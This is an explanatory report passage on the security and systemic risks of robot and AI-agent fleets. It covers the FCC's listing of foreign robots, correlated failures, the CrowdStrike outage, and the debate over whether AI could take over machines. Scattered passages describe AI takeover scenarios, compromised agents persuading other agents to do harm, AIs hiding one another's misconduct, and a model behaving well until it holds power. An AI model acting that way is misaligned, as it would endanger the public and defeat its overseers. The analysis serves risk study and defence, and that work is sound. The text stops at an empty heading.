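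The FCC (2026) took its reasons from a group of agencies convened by the White House, whose findings it must follow by law. The agencies found that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the economy and national security, and that hostile actors could use the robots' data to watch Americans or could "remotely commandeer the robots". On the same day, the FCC also listed foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, for similar reasons, including the fear that foreign firms could turn the inverters off.

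The listing covers machines that move on the ground, work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as movement, perception or remote command. Under the definition reproduced in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, the software may run on the robot or elsewhere, and includes the weights of an AI model. Humanoids, warehouse robots, pavement delivery robots and many robot vacuum cleaners meet this definition. It excludes robotaxis and other connected road vehicles, as well as trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial arms. The FCC had already listed foreign-made drones in December 2025.

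A robot counts as foreign unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029, as the law firm Sidley explains in *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). Parts from allied countries count as foreign too.

The restrictions have large exemptions. They apply only to new models, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Shops can keep selling models the FCC has already approved, owners can keep their robots, and the rule doesn't limit what federal agencies can buy. Makers can also ask the Department of War for an exemption, but they must submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for hiring, factory space and investment. By late October the department had exempted products from Husqvarna and the South Korean firm T-Robotics,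 according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Several American companies had also obtained exemptions, including Matic Robots of California, which makes a robotic floor cleaner.

Many makers object that the 65% threshold is almost impossible to meet. Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that founders of robot startups complain that many American motors, sensors and actuators (the parts that move a robot's joints) are too expensive, slow to arrive or unavailable. Employees have reportedly flown parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes going. The robotics adviser Georg Stieler told Demaitre that the rule could cut researchers and startups off from cheap Chinese robots before comparable ones exist elsewhere. Alden replies that a company or research institution can still import up to 4,000 units of each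 model for testing and development. But the FCC has proposed, with Alden's support, cutting that number to 40, which would make this reply much weaker.

Other American makers welcome the rule. The head of Standard Bots, which builds industrial robots in New York State, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Demaitre that the company had advocated this kind of action at the White House and in Congress. Digital Trends reports that Agility Robotics expects the rule to protect it from cheaper Chinese competitors. Their support is weak evidence that the rule improves safety, because they would gain from it even if foreign robots were harmless.

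### Robots made at home

A rule about where robots come from does not change central control at home. Suppose the delivery company replaces its 1,000 robots with American ones that pass the 65% test. Sidley notes that the listing does not apply to these robots, so they need no exemption. The company can still run them from one server, with one signing key and one update channel. An intruder who gets into the server, or a dishonest manager, can still reach all 1,000 robots.

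The test also gives imperfect protection against foreign governments. It is based on where a robot was built and what its parts cost, but the robot receives its commands through software. The Department of War asks where a robot's design and software come from only when the maker wants an exemption. Alden, who supports the listing, acknowledges that it may miss a foreign-owned company that manufactures in America and catch an American company that manufactures abroad. Unless another rule prevented it, a Chinese-owned firm could build its robots in Ohio and send their updates from Shenzhen.

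Cost is also a poor guide to control, because the parts that connect a robot to the network may be among its cheapest. A separate rule partly closes this gap. Since 13 October, the FCC has refused to approve devices that contain certain chips and other logic components from companies named on the list. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC soon barred two products because they contained components from a subsidiary of Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Companies not on the list can still supply such parts.

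Updates pose a harder problem. Under rules from December 2025, robots on the list could not have received even a security patch without special permission. The FCC waived this prohibition on the day of the listing, so foreign robots it has already approved can receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to the notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Without the waiver, known flaws would have stayed open to any intruder. But the waiver also keeps open the update channel that a government would use to commandeer the robots through their maker.

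Other American restrictions come closer to addressing who could command the machines. The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, which Sidley compares with the listing, restricts software with ties to China or Russia from model year 2027 and connection hardware with such ties three years later. In July the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). These measures are better aimed at foreign governments, but they do not limit how many American machines one American server can command.

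The listing still has some use. If fewer foreign-made robots reach the market, a foreign government will probably have fewer makers to compel and fewer chances to hide something in the hardware. Congress could also regulate control servers and signing keys, whatever the FCC does about imports. But the objection to the listing alone holds for intruders and for insiders at American companies, and partly for foreign governments that can reach a robot through its software.

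This also holds for the American government. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state and military officials among the most likely plotters, and a government can most easily compel companies on its own soil. Moving robot factories from Shenzhen to Ohio would make it harder for the Chinese government to compel their owners, but easier for the American government. Americans would be safer from their own government only if courts, legislators or the company's staff could stop an unlawful order before the robots carried it out.

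## The view that shared parts could fail together with no one in command

A fleet can fail together even if nobody, human or machine, gives it a harmful order. Suppose each of the delivery company's 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of breaking down in a given year. If the breakdowns are independent, the company loses about 10 robots a year, give or take 3. It loses 20 or more about once in 300 years, and the chance of losing all 1,000 in one year is 1 in 10^2000.

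Now suppose the robots share a single fault that has a 1% chance each year of disabling all of them, and they never break down individually. The average loss is still 10 robots a year, because 1% of 1,000 is 10, so the long-run average doesn't distinguish this fleet from the first. But the company loses the whole fleet in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the others. A short record is likely to make this fleet look safer than the first, because it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without losing a robot.

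Risk analysts distinguish such cases with a measure called expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years. Here the worst years are the worst 5%, or five in a typical century. The shared fault disables all 1,000 robots in one of those five years and none in the other four, so the expected shortfall is 200 robots, or 20% of the fleet. With independent breakdowns it is about 17 robots, or 1.7%. A larger fleet lowers the percentage only in the independent case. With 100,000 robots it falls to about 1.07%, and it approaches 1% as the fleet grows further, while the figure for the shared fault stays at 20%.

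The company could also divide the robots into ten groups of 100 and give each group its own software. The table compares the options.

| Fleet of 1,000 robots | Average yearly loss | Average loss in the worst 5% of years | Yearly chance of losing every robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent breakdowns, 1% each | 10 | 17 | Practically zero |
| One shared fault, 1% | 10 | 200 | 1% |
| Ten groups, each with its own fault, 1% | 10 | 109 | Practically zero |
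| Ten groups, each with its own fault, 3% | 30 | 175 | Practically zero |

With ten groups at 1% each, the company almost halves the expected shortfall, though it loses at least one group about one year in ten. Ten programs are probably harder to test well than one, so the last row raises each group's risk to 3%. The company would then lose three times as many robots on average as with one shared program, and do only slightly better in the worst years. Sharing one well-tested program is therefore a reasonable choice for a company that considers only how many robots it loses.

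Sharing a part is a worse choice if losing every robot at once would be a disaster in itself. That may well be true in a city, where robotaxis stalled by outages have already blocked streets. If harm grew with the square of the number of robots halted, the shared fault would do about 91 times as much harm on average as the independent breakdowns, even though both halt the same average number of robots.

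### A floor that a larger fleet does not lower

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) turned this reasoning into a general theory. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, borrowed the mathematics that banks use for loans that default together. Their second chapter covers any group of AI agents that share a model, including agents that write software or sort patients by urgency.

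In their model, the harm each agent causes has two parts. One is the agent's own bad luck, which averages μ and is independent of everyone else's. The other is a shared shock, such as a bad update to the model, which has probability p and adds harm M to every agent at once. As the fleet grows, the individual luck averages out. If w is the fraction of worst cases that count towards the expected shortfall, 5% in the examples here, then the expected shortfall per agent tends to

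M × p / w + μ

while the ordinary average is only M × p + μ. For the robots with a single shared fault, M is 1, p is 0.01 and μ is zero, which gives the 20% above. The formula holds as long as p is no larger than w. If the fault struck more often than one year in twenty, every one of the worst years would include it, and the expected shortfall would be the whole fleet.

The formula does not include the number of agents, so Nagaraj and Lee call the result a floor, meaning that adding agents does not bring the risk below it. In their example, M is 1, p is 3% and μ is 0.15, which gives a floor of 0.75, about four times the average harm of 0.18. When they simulated fleets of up to 2,048 agents, the expected shortfall settled at 0.752.

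When harm can't be undone, they conclude that watching the agents more closely makes no difference, because the harm is done by the time a reviewer notices. Suppose that each agent normally has a 1% chance of doing something irreversible, and that a shared shock with a probability of 3% raises this to 50%. The expected shortfall, meaning the average share of agents that cause such harm in the worst 5% of cases, is then 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.03 / 0.05, or about 30%. The operator can reduce the second term by exposing fewer agents to the shock or by removing the agents' ability to cause the harm.

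That last point follows from Nagaraj and Lee's stated assumption that reviewers act only after the event. A monitor that could block a robot's movement before it happened would count as prevention. So would a speed cap that the delivery company's update channel cannot change, but not a dashboard showing which robots have hit someone. A staged release reduces exposure. While only ten of the 1,000 robots have the new version, the expected shortfall in this example is about 1.3% instead of 30%.

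### Whether different models fail differently

Using several models may not prevent shared failures. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to depend on a few similar models, because only well-funded developers can afford to train a leading one. Models from different companies may also be alike, because their training data overlap and developers may come to train them on text generated by other models. Testing each system separately can miss flaws and biases that systems share, since a system can work as intended on its own and still contribute to serious harm across a network.

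There is some evidence that copies of one model make similar errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents running the same language model answered 50 forecasting questions, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula, N / (1 + (N − 1) × r), gives the number of independent forecasters equivalent to N forecasters whose errors have correlation r. Ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a hundred would be equivalent to less than 1.5. When ten of the agents traded in a simulated market, the market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

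The agents tended to be either all correct or all wrong, so if the delivery company had ten copies of its model vote on whether a snow-covered kerb was safe, a unanimous vote would be much weaker evidence than it seemed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that operators may mistake agreement among copies for reliability.

Using different models may not prevent shared failures. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree whenever both are right. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42%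 and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for the same answer, which would also help explain why the accurate ones look so similar. Such mistakes cannot easily explain the results of Kim and colleagues' second experiment, in which 20 models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions. The models' ratings again differed from human ratings in similar ways, although the human ratings are themselves a matter of opinion.

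Different models still help somewhat, since 60% agreement on wrong answers is well short of 100%, but counting suppliers overstates the protection they give. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave relative to one another and checking the result against actual failures. The delivery company could run two candidate models on the same thousand difficult street scenes and count how often both fail on the same scene. All the evidence here comes from language models working with text, so the correlation between two models that steer robots could be higher or lower.

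### Faults that spread from one agent to the next

A shared shock hits every agent directly, whereas in contagion the fault starts in one agent and spreads to others. How far it spreads depends mostly on b, the average number of further agents to which each compromised agent passes the fault. If b is 0.8, the first agent passes it to 0.8 others on average, those pass it to 0.64 more, and so on. The average total, including the first agent, is 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5 agents. It would be about 5 whether the fleet had 1,000 agents or a million.

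If b is above 1, each round is larger than the last until the fault begins to run out of agents it has not yet reached. Nagaraj and Lee use a formula from the study of epidemics to work out where this ends. Let S be the share of the fleet that the fault finally reaches. An average agent is then on the receiving end of b × S transmissions. If these land at random, the chance that a given agent receives none is exp(−bS), where exp is the exponential function. The agents that receive none are the ones that escape, and their share is 1 − S. Therefore

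S = 1 − exp(−bS)

In their example, technical links between agents, such as shared passwords and tools, give b = 0.8, so a fault that spreads only through these links dies out. But the agents can also write to one another, and a compromised agent can ask another to do something harmful while making the request look authorised. The second agent, which has not been hacked, carries out the request with its own legitimate permissions. If this kind of persuasion adds 0.4, b rises to 1.2 and the equation gives S = 0.314, which means the fault reaches about 31% of the fleet. To check, 1.2 × 0.314 is 0.377, exp(−0.377) is 0.686, and 1 − 0.686 is 0.314.

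One compromised agent sets off an outbreak of that size only about 31% of the time, because the chain often breaks in the first few steps. Still, a security team that checked only the technical links would have declared this fleet safe. If persuasion added 0.8 instead of 0.4, an outbreak would reach 64% of the fleet.

The example depends on adding the two numbers, which is correct only if an agent that has been talked into something can then spread the fault in both ways. Nagaraj and Lee show that if it can pass on the persuasive message but not the technical attack, the larger of the two numbers determines the outcome. Here that is 0.8, so the fault would die out. They think addition is usually right where agents work on shared files, because the harmful act may be to write something that other agents read. Addition is much less plausible for delivery robots that exchange only bids for orders.

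Segmentation limits an outbreak in proportion to the number of groups. With b = 2, a fault can reach 80% of an undivided fleet, 20% of a fleet in four isolated groups and 5% of one in sixteen. These figures assume the fault starts in one place, as accidents usually do. An attacker who plants it in all sixteen groups reaches the full 80%. The company must separate the groups' conversations as well as their passwords. If persuasion alone gives a b above 1, an outbreak can cross the whole fleet no matter how finely the company has divided the technical links.

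### Following the others under stress

Nagaraj and Lee's most surprising result concerns agents that take some notice of what the others are doing but share no model and pass no faults to one another.

Their numbers fit the delivery robots if harm means lost time. Suppose each robot runs a different model and loses an average of 15 minutes a day to its own hesitations. Each robot also slows down when the others do, adding a fraction d of the fleet's average delay to its own. The average delay A is then 15 + d × A, so A = 15 / (1 − d). On ordinary days the robots respond little to one another, d is 0.1, and the average delay is 16.7 minutes. On foggy days they rely more on what the others do, d is 0.6, and the average delay is 37.5 minutes. The average delay more than doubles in the fog, even though the robots' own hesitations still account for only 15 minutes.

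If 3% of days are foggy, the average delay is 17.3 minutes over all days and 29.2 minutes over the worst 5%. Neither more robots nor more varied software would close that gap, because it is caused by the change in d. If d were always 0.6, the fleet would be slow every day but would have no especially bad days unless something else went wrong, in which case the same deference would make the shared shock two and a half times as large.

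One could object that the robots share the fog. Nagaraj and Lee accept that such agents share the environment in which they interact, though nothing else, and argue that buying different models does not change this. They suggest designing agents so that they do not defer more when conditions are bad, or dividing them into groups that face separate conditions. With the second remedy, the gap shrinks slowly as groups are added. In the delivery example, splitting the fleet into 16 groups cuts it from about 12 minutes to 2.3, and 64 groups still leave 1.1. Each group must also face separate weather, which is hard to arrange in one city.

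Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that AI agents defer more under stress, but it is unknown whether they do. An experiment they cite found language models less inclined than finance professionals to follow the crowd, but it did not test them under stress. They propose repeating the experiment with less time, poorer information or a heavier penalty for being wrong alone. If stress did not change how much agents defer, this particular danger would disappear.

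### Estimating what has hardly ever happened

Nagaraj and Lee's examples use only illustrative numbers to show how the mechanisms work. Their agents are software, connected at random, and their "harm" has no physical units. Physical robots differ from these agents in ways that could reduce or increase harm. Robots mainly meet other robots nearby, and their motors limit what they can do. But when one stops on a narrow pavement, the next may be unable to pass even if both are working properly.

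The most important value in the formulas, the yearly chance of a fleet-wide failure, is also the hardest to obtain, because an operator may have seen one such failure or none. If the delivery company has run for ten years without losing the fleet, the risk could easily be 1% a year. It could also be 10%, since the company would still have a 35% chance of going ten years without a loss. The expected shortfall would be 20% of the fleet in the first case and the whole fleet in the second. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend assuming a range of values and seeing how much the conclusions change.

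Fleet-wide records leave the cause of a shared failure unclear. If half of a company's robots stop within ten minutes, they may have the same defect, one may have passed a fault to the rest, or some may have stopped as a precaution when others did. Each cause needs a different repair, but all three can produce the same totals. To tell them apart, the company would have to vary the design between groups of robots, for example by letting only some groups exchange messages, and compare the results.

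### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-documented recent case involved office computers and servers. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program called Falcon that watches customers' machines for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a small file of new detection rules that crashed the Windows computers that received it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had reached about 8.5 million machines by then.

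That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the effects were widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, put the damage at billions of dollars and said the victims included governments and infrastructure operators.

The mistake was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of rule had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm for months because every rule of that type accepted any value in the last field, so the program never looked for a 21st value. One of the rules sent on 19 July required a specific value there, and the program tried to read past the end of its list, causing a memory error. Because Falcon ran partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed all of Windows.

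CrowdStrike had several safeguards, which also failed together. Its automated tests used wildcards in the last field, as did the stress test in March. Four earlier sets of rules had worked on customers' machines, which increased the staff's confidence. The software that checked new rules before release was based on the assumption that the program would supply 21 values. More checks of the same kind would have added little, much as consulting ten copies of one model adds little to consulting one, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes.

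CrowdStrike staged its releases of new program versions, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules to everyone at once because it wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. An operator of robots could easily make the same distinction, testing new driving software for weeks while sending map changes and lists of closed streets to the whole fleet within minutes. Such a file can halt the robots, just as a new program can, if it triggers a defect that is already in all of them.

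In the terms used above, this was a shared shock without contagion. No crashed computer infected another, so dividing the customers' internal networks would not have helped. A staged release almost certainly would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the rules to one machine in a hundred and waited an hour or two, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Variety in operating systems also helped, because Macs and Linux computers kept working. Windows machines that happened to be offline during the 78 minutes kept working too.

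Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and published instructions for fixing machines by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash. A robot that crashes whenever it starts up would also need repair by hand, because it can't stay running long enough to download a fix. If each repair took a technician 15 minutes, a team of 20 would need twelve and a half hours to restart the delivery fleet, not counting the time to find and reach the robots.

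CrowdStrike changed its process within weeks. It now sends detection rules to successively larger groups of machines, pausing to check for problems before each step, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. The company also corrected the mismatch, made the program check the list's length before reading from it, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

The rest of the industry took longer. That November, Microsoft (2024) announced that it and its security partners would release all updates to security products gradually, and that it was building a tool to repair crashed machines remotely. On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced that a platform for running security programs outside the kernel was ready for general use. CrowdStrike is one of the companies that worked on it, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5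 millones de equipos* (2026). A program that crashes outside the kernel need not crash the whole computer, though security programs can still fail and, as IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* points out, their makers will not all move them out of the kernel at once. A delivery robot could similarly have its brakes controlled by a separate small computer that keeps working when the main one fails.

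The CrowdStrike outage is strong evidence that one careless release can disable millions of machines within an hour and a half, even without AI, but much weaker evidence that such a failure could cause a lasting catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models and infrastructure, but they insist that anyone predicting a permanent catastrophe must also explain why people could not intervene or recover. People did intervene and recover in July 2024, though their task was easier than it would have been against an intruder or a misaligned AI, which could hide, change passwords or strike again after the repair.

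## The view that the danger is overstated

Most sceptics accept that robots can do harm, but they mainly doubt that an AI, or anyone else, could turn a great many machines against people and keep control of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but only over decades. They would also rather limit what AI systems can access than rely on giving the systems the right goals.

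Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements showed it would miss. They don't treat accidents and misuse as speculative, and they leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Many makers, many systems

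The delivery company's control server can send 1,000 robots to a hospital, but it can't move a single robotaxi or crop-spraying drone. Other companies run those with their own servers and signing keys, so an intruder has to break into each one separately. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of getting into each of ten such fleets. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of capturing all ten is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten if they all ran on a single system.

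The chance of capturing at least one of the ten separate fleets is 65%, so variety brings more small disasters but fewer large ones, which is usually better. This assumes the fleets are captured independently, but fleets with different owners can share a chip, a code library or an AI model. CrowdStrike's customers ran thousands of separate networks, which still crashed together. Narayanan and Kapoor share this worry. They cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s and warn that a flaw in one AI model could expose every application built on it. They also concede that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data, but argue that so much concentration would be a bigger problem than the accident and that governments should prevent it. The argument that having many makers limits large disasters therefore holds only while the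 market stays divided.

An attacker might also get around the differences between machines by controlling a service used with many of them. A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, pointed out that an AI in control of an online map service could reroute human drivers in every make of car. Another reader did not see how traffic jams could lead to taking over the world. That is a fair objection to talk of a takeover, but a traffic jam could still harm people, for example by delaying an ambulance with a patient inside.

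### Who would repair the machines?

Lee thinks an AI takeover would fail for lack of workers. In a 2023 essay for Understanding AI, he argued that nobody can control the world without workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. He wrote that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines or buried cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Lee and Turchin both argued that without people to do this work, an AI would soon lose its electricity.

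When a reader brought up Karnofsky's argument that a huge number of AI copies could defeat humanity, Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. Lee argued that it would need a permit to build a large factory for killer robots, and that local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would have to build ports and airports first, and someone would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but not the heavy equipment that a world war requires.

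Karnofsky's scenario for 2036 has other gaps. Someone would have to divide up the work among hundreds of millions of new workers, and robot designs would need prototypes, testing and suppliers. Rival governments would probably not leave such an AI to a private company. They would want it for weapons and surveillance, and might attack one another's data centres to stop it. But this risk also supports Karnofsky's scenario, because a government that feared attack would move its AI to a guarded site with its own power supply, much like the safe headquarters he thought the AIs would have to find for themselves.

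Lee's factory story assumes that the AI has to build its own machines, but it would need no permits if companies and armies had already put it in charge of theirs. Lee accepts this. He told a reader that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he proposes keeping it away from weapons and key infrastructure. Another reader objected that this would give up much of what robots could add to the economy. Lee's reassurance therefore depends on people limiting what AI controls, and companies that run fleets of machines have strong commercial reasons not to.

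The debate has since shifted to timing. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed watching for the point at which a population of AIs could survive and grow without any people, and thought this could plausibly happen within five to ten years. Lee disagreed with her in a recorded debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), and put the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median guess was 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

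Lee's main evidence is how slowly robots spread even when they work. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose pavement robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour, and had expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repair costs and thin profits are the reason. He also doubts that AIs would have the unwritten knowledge that keeps complicated machines running. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants.

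Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this kind of work because chip production can't keep up with demand. She added that a capable enough AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and learn by trial and error. She also suspects that software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI would immediately make existing robots more useful.

A self-sufficient AI would also need enough robots. Cotra thinks makers already produce something like 10,000 humanoids a year. If they doubled production every year from there, they would have built about 10 million after ten years and would pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Whether her forecast is plausible therefore depends heavily on how many robots would be enough, and neither she nor Lee claims to know.

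People could also do the physical work that AI systems can't. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how AI might speed up physical production, begins with AI directing human workers and only later moves to factories that robots run alone. Daniel Kokotajlo described a similar scenario to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez, in which car factories are converted to make robots and an AI coaches unskilled workers through their phones. Lee agrees that a society run this way would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people would refuse to take part, and he doubts that a few thousand workers would be enough, because a great many places, such as a mine in Chile, would need someone there to do the 1% of the job that the robot can't.

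Some items on Lee's 2023 list are out of date. He now says that Waymo, the robotaxi company, has working self-driving technology, so driving is no longer a good example of something robots can't do. Repair is a better example. The 96 robots that learned to package phones recovered from faults with a restart, but a restart can't fix a worn-out motor, which is the kind of breakdown Lee has in mind.

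Even if he is right about all of this, it rules out only a lasting takeover, not a terrorist attack or a faulty update.

### Robots built for one job

Most robots can do very little. A robot vacuum cleaner can't pick up a knife, and the delivery company's robots can't open a door. Vermeer and colleagues want to keep it that way where possible by borrowing the principle of least functionality from computer security. Makers would leave out any arm, sensor or computing power that a robot's job doesn't require.

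Humanoid robots could do more, but they still had limits at the start of 2026. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) judged some of them ready for simple assembly and inspection, but listed battery life and safety among the barriers to using them at home. It put average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024. It also found a shortage of training data. The largest robot datasets hold about a million recorded attempts at tasks, while language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments.

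That shortage of data may not last. The 96 robots learned from their own attempts, so a working fleet can produce the data it needs. One packaging task is much narrower than housework, but the review's limits are best read as applying to January 2026.

A more serious problem is that a machine doesn't have to be versatile to be dangerous. A 30-kilogram delivery robot moving at four miles an hour has about 48 joules of kinetic energy, the energy of its motion. A two-tonne car at 30 miles an hour can't handle objects, but it has about 180,000 joules, nearly 4,000 times as much. Weapons can also be both dangerous and highly specialised. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes drones that carry out precision attacks, some by exploding, and ground vehicles that carry guns or grenade launchers. The argument works well for vacuum cleaners and pavement robots, but it is weak for cars and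 fails for armed drones.

### "If properly applied"

Narayanan and Kapoor think the methods engineers have long used to make dangerous machines safer will work on AI. These include the safe stop; the circuit breaker, which stops operations when a measurement passes a set limit; and the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task requires. The delivery company could program its server to send no more than 30 robots to one street, and could bar the dispatcher's account from changing software. The company needn't know whether a bad order comes from a thief, a programming error or a misaligned AI, because these measures work the same way in each case.

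In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a 2025 follow-up, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Vermeer and colleagues imagined the attack on the Los Angeles ports, but they think existing practice, "if properly applied", could mitigate the risks from robots in most settings. Their proposals include radio beacons that keep robots away from refineries, limits on speed and grip, and a rule that robots accept new software only while parked at an authorised charging station and connected by wire.

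The charging rule would stop an intruder from rewriting a robot's software in the middle of a delivery, but a bad update signed by the company would still reach all 1,000 robots when they charged overnight. Vermeer and colleagues also want an encrypted wireless link that lets authorised people steer a robot away from danger, and that link would be an attractive target for an intruder.

The condition "if properly applied" is important because companies don't always follow known security advice. Security engineers have long warned against shared passwords, yet the maker of the lawnmowers that IOActive hacked had built one in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the market and regulators to punish such carelessness, as they say happened with self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving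 unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

This is good evidence about ordinary crashes, which happen often enough for customers and regulators to compare companies. It is much weaker evidence about failures that stop or misdirect a whole fleet. A company at risk of such a failure can easily go ten years without one, and nobody can punish it for a disaster that hasn't happened. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that a company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation.

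Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about testing has a similar weakness. They say an AI has to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry would never be given important work. Such testing should catch clumsy systems, but it might miss one that behaved well until it had power. They treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem and say developers can detect it with the help of AI. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that detecting it is harder than it sounds. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a rebuttal, also disputes that people can control advanced AI without technical breakthroughs. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about control rests partly on a forecast that AI systems won't be much more capable than people who use AI.

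In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions on what AI companies may release. They argue that restrictions would help for only a few months, until similar models became widely available. But they acknowledge that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to reorganise before they can use a new tool, that power grids and hospitals have weak defences, and that the American government has done little about it. They therefore argue that people could handle the risk with ordinary methods, without claiming that people are doing so.

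### As robots become more general

As machines gain skills, the argument from specialised machines weakens fastest, because each new skill gives an intruder something else to misuse. The argument from repair weakens too, though perhaps slowly. Lee says he would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids multiplied quickly, even with clumsy hands, since people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. If most progress came from robots bolted to factory floors, he would expect people to remain essential. Cotra would rather count the people the world's AIs depend on, which she guesses is tens of millions today. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might manage with people it had coerced or won over.

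Incompatibility between systems protects people no matter what the robots can do. General-purpose robots could still weaken that protection indirectly, if only a few companies can afford to train the models and dozens of brands end up using the same ones.

Some safety measures, such as restricted accounts and staged updates, work as well for a humanoid robot as for a robot vacuum cleaner. Physical limits are harder to impose, because a robot strong enough to lift a patient can also injure one. Vermeer and colleagues make their main exception here, for the agile robots with human-level AI in their worst case. They would consider banning such robots in some places, but they expect any ban to be costly and hard to enforce, since a maker could obey its wording and still defeat its purpose.

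### Four questions of fact

Much of the disagreement comes down to things that people can check.

| Question | Evidence for the sceptics | Evidence against them |
|---|---|---|
| How much control do machines share? | Owners keep separate servers and keys, and robots refuse unsafe commands | A few servers, update channels or models can change what most machines do |
| How far does one breach reach? | Intruders get one machine or one small group at a time | One password or flaw opens a whole fleet, or several |
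| What do AI agents do together? | They work at cross purposes, or report one another | They pass on harmful instructions or hide one another's misconduct |
| Can people stop the machines? | Staff notice quickly, and the halt works without the captured server | The halt uses the same server, or stopping everything does serious harm itself |

The four views don't depend equally on the answers. An AI that meant to keep control of many machines could do so only if people failed to stop it, and if it worked through many copies or agents, those would have to cooperate. A thief with a stolen password needs only machines that follow commands, not cooperation among AIs. A bad update requires even less, because it can do its damage in the hour before anyone tries to shut the machines down.

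## How robot and vehicle fleets are controlled today

In most fleets today, each machine steers and brakes for itself, while the operator's servers tell it where to go and update the software that drives it. Operators seldom control every movement remotely, but they can usually redirect or stop their machines. Machines differ much more in how they respond to a lost connection, from a vacuum cleaner that keeps cleaning to a taxi that stops in the fast lane.

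### Robotaxis

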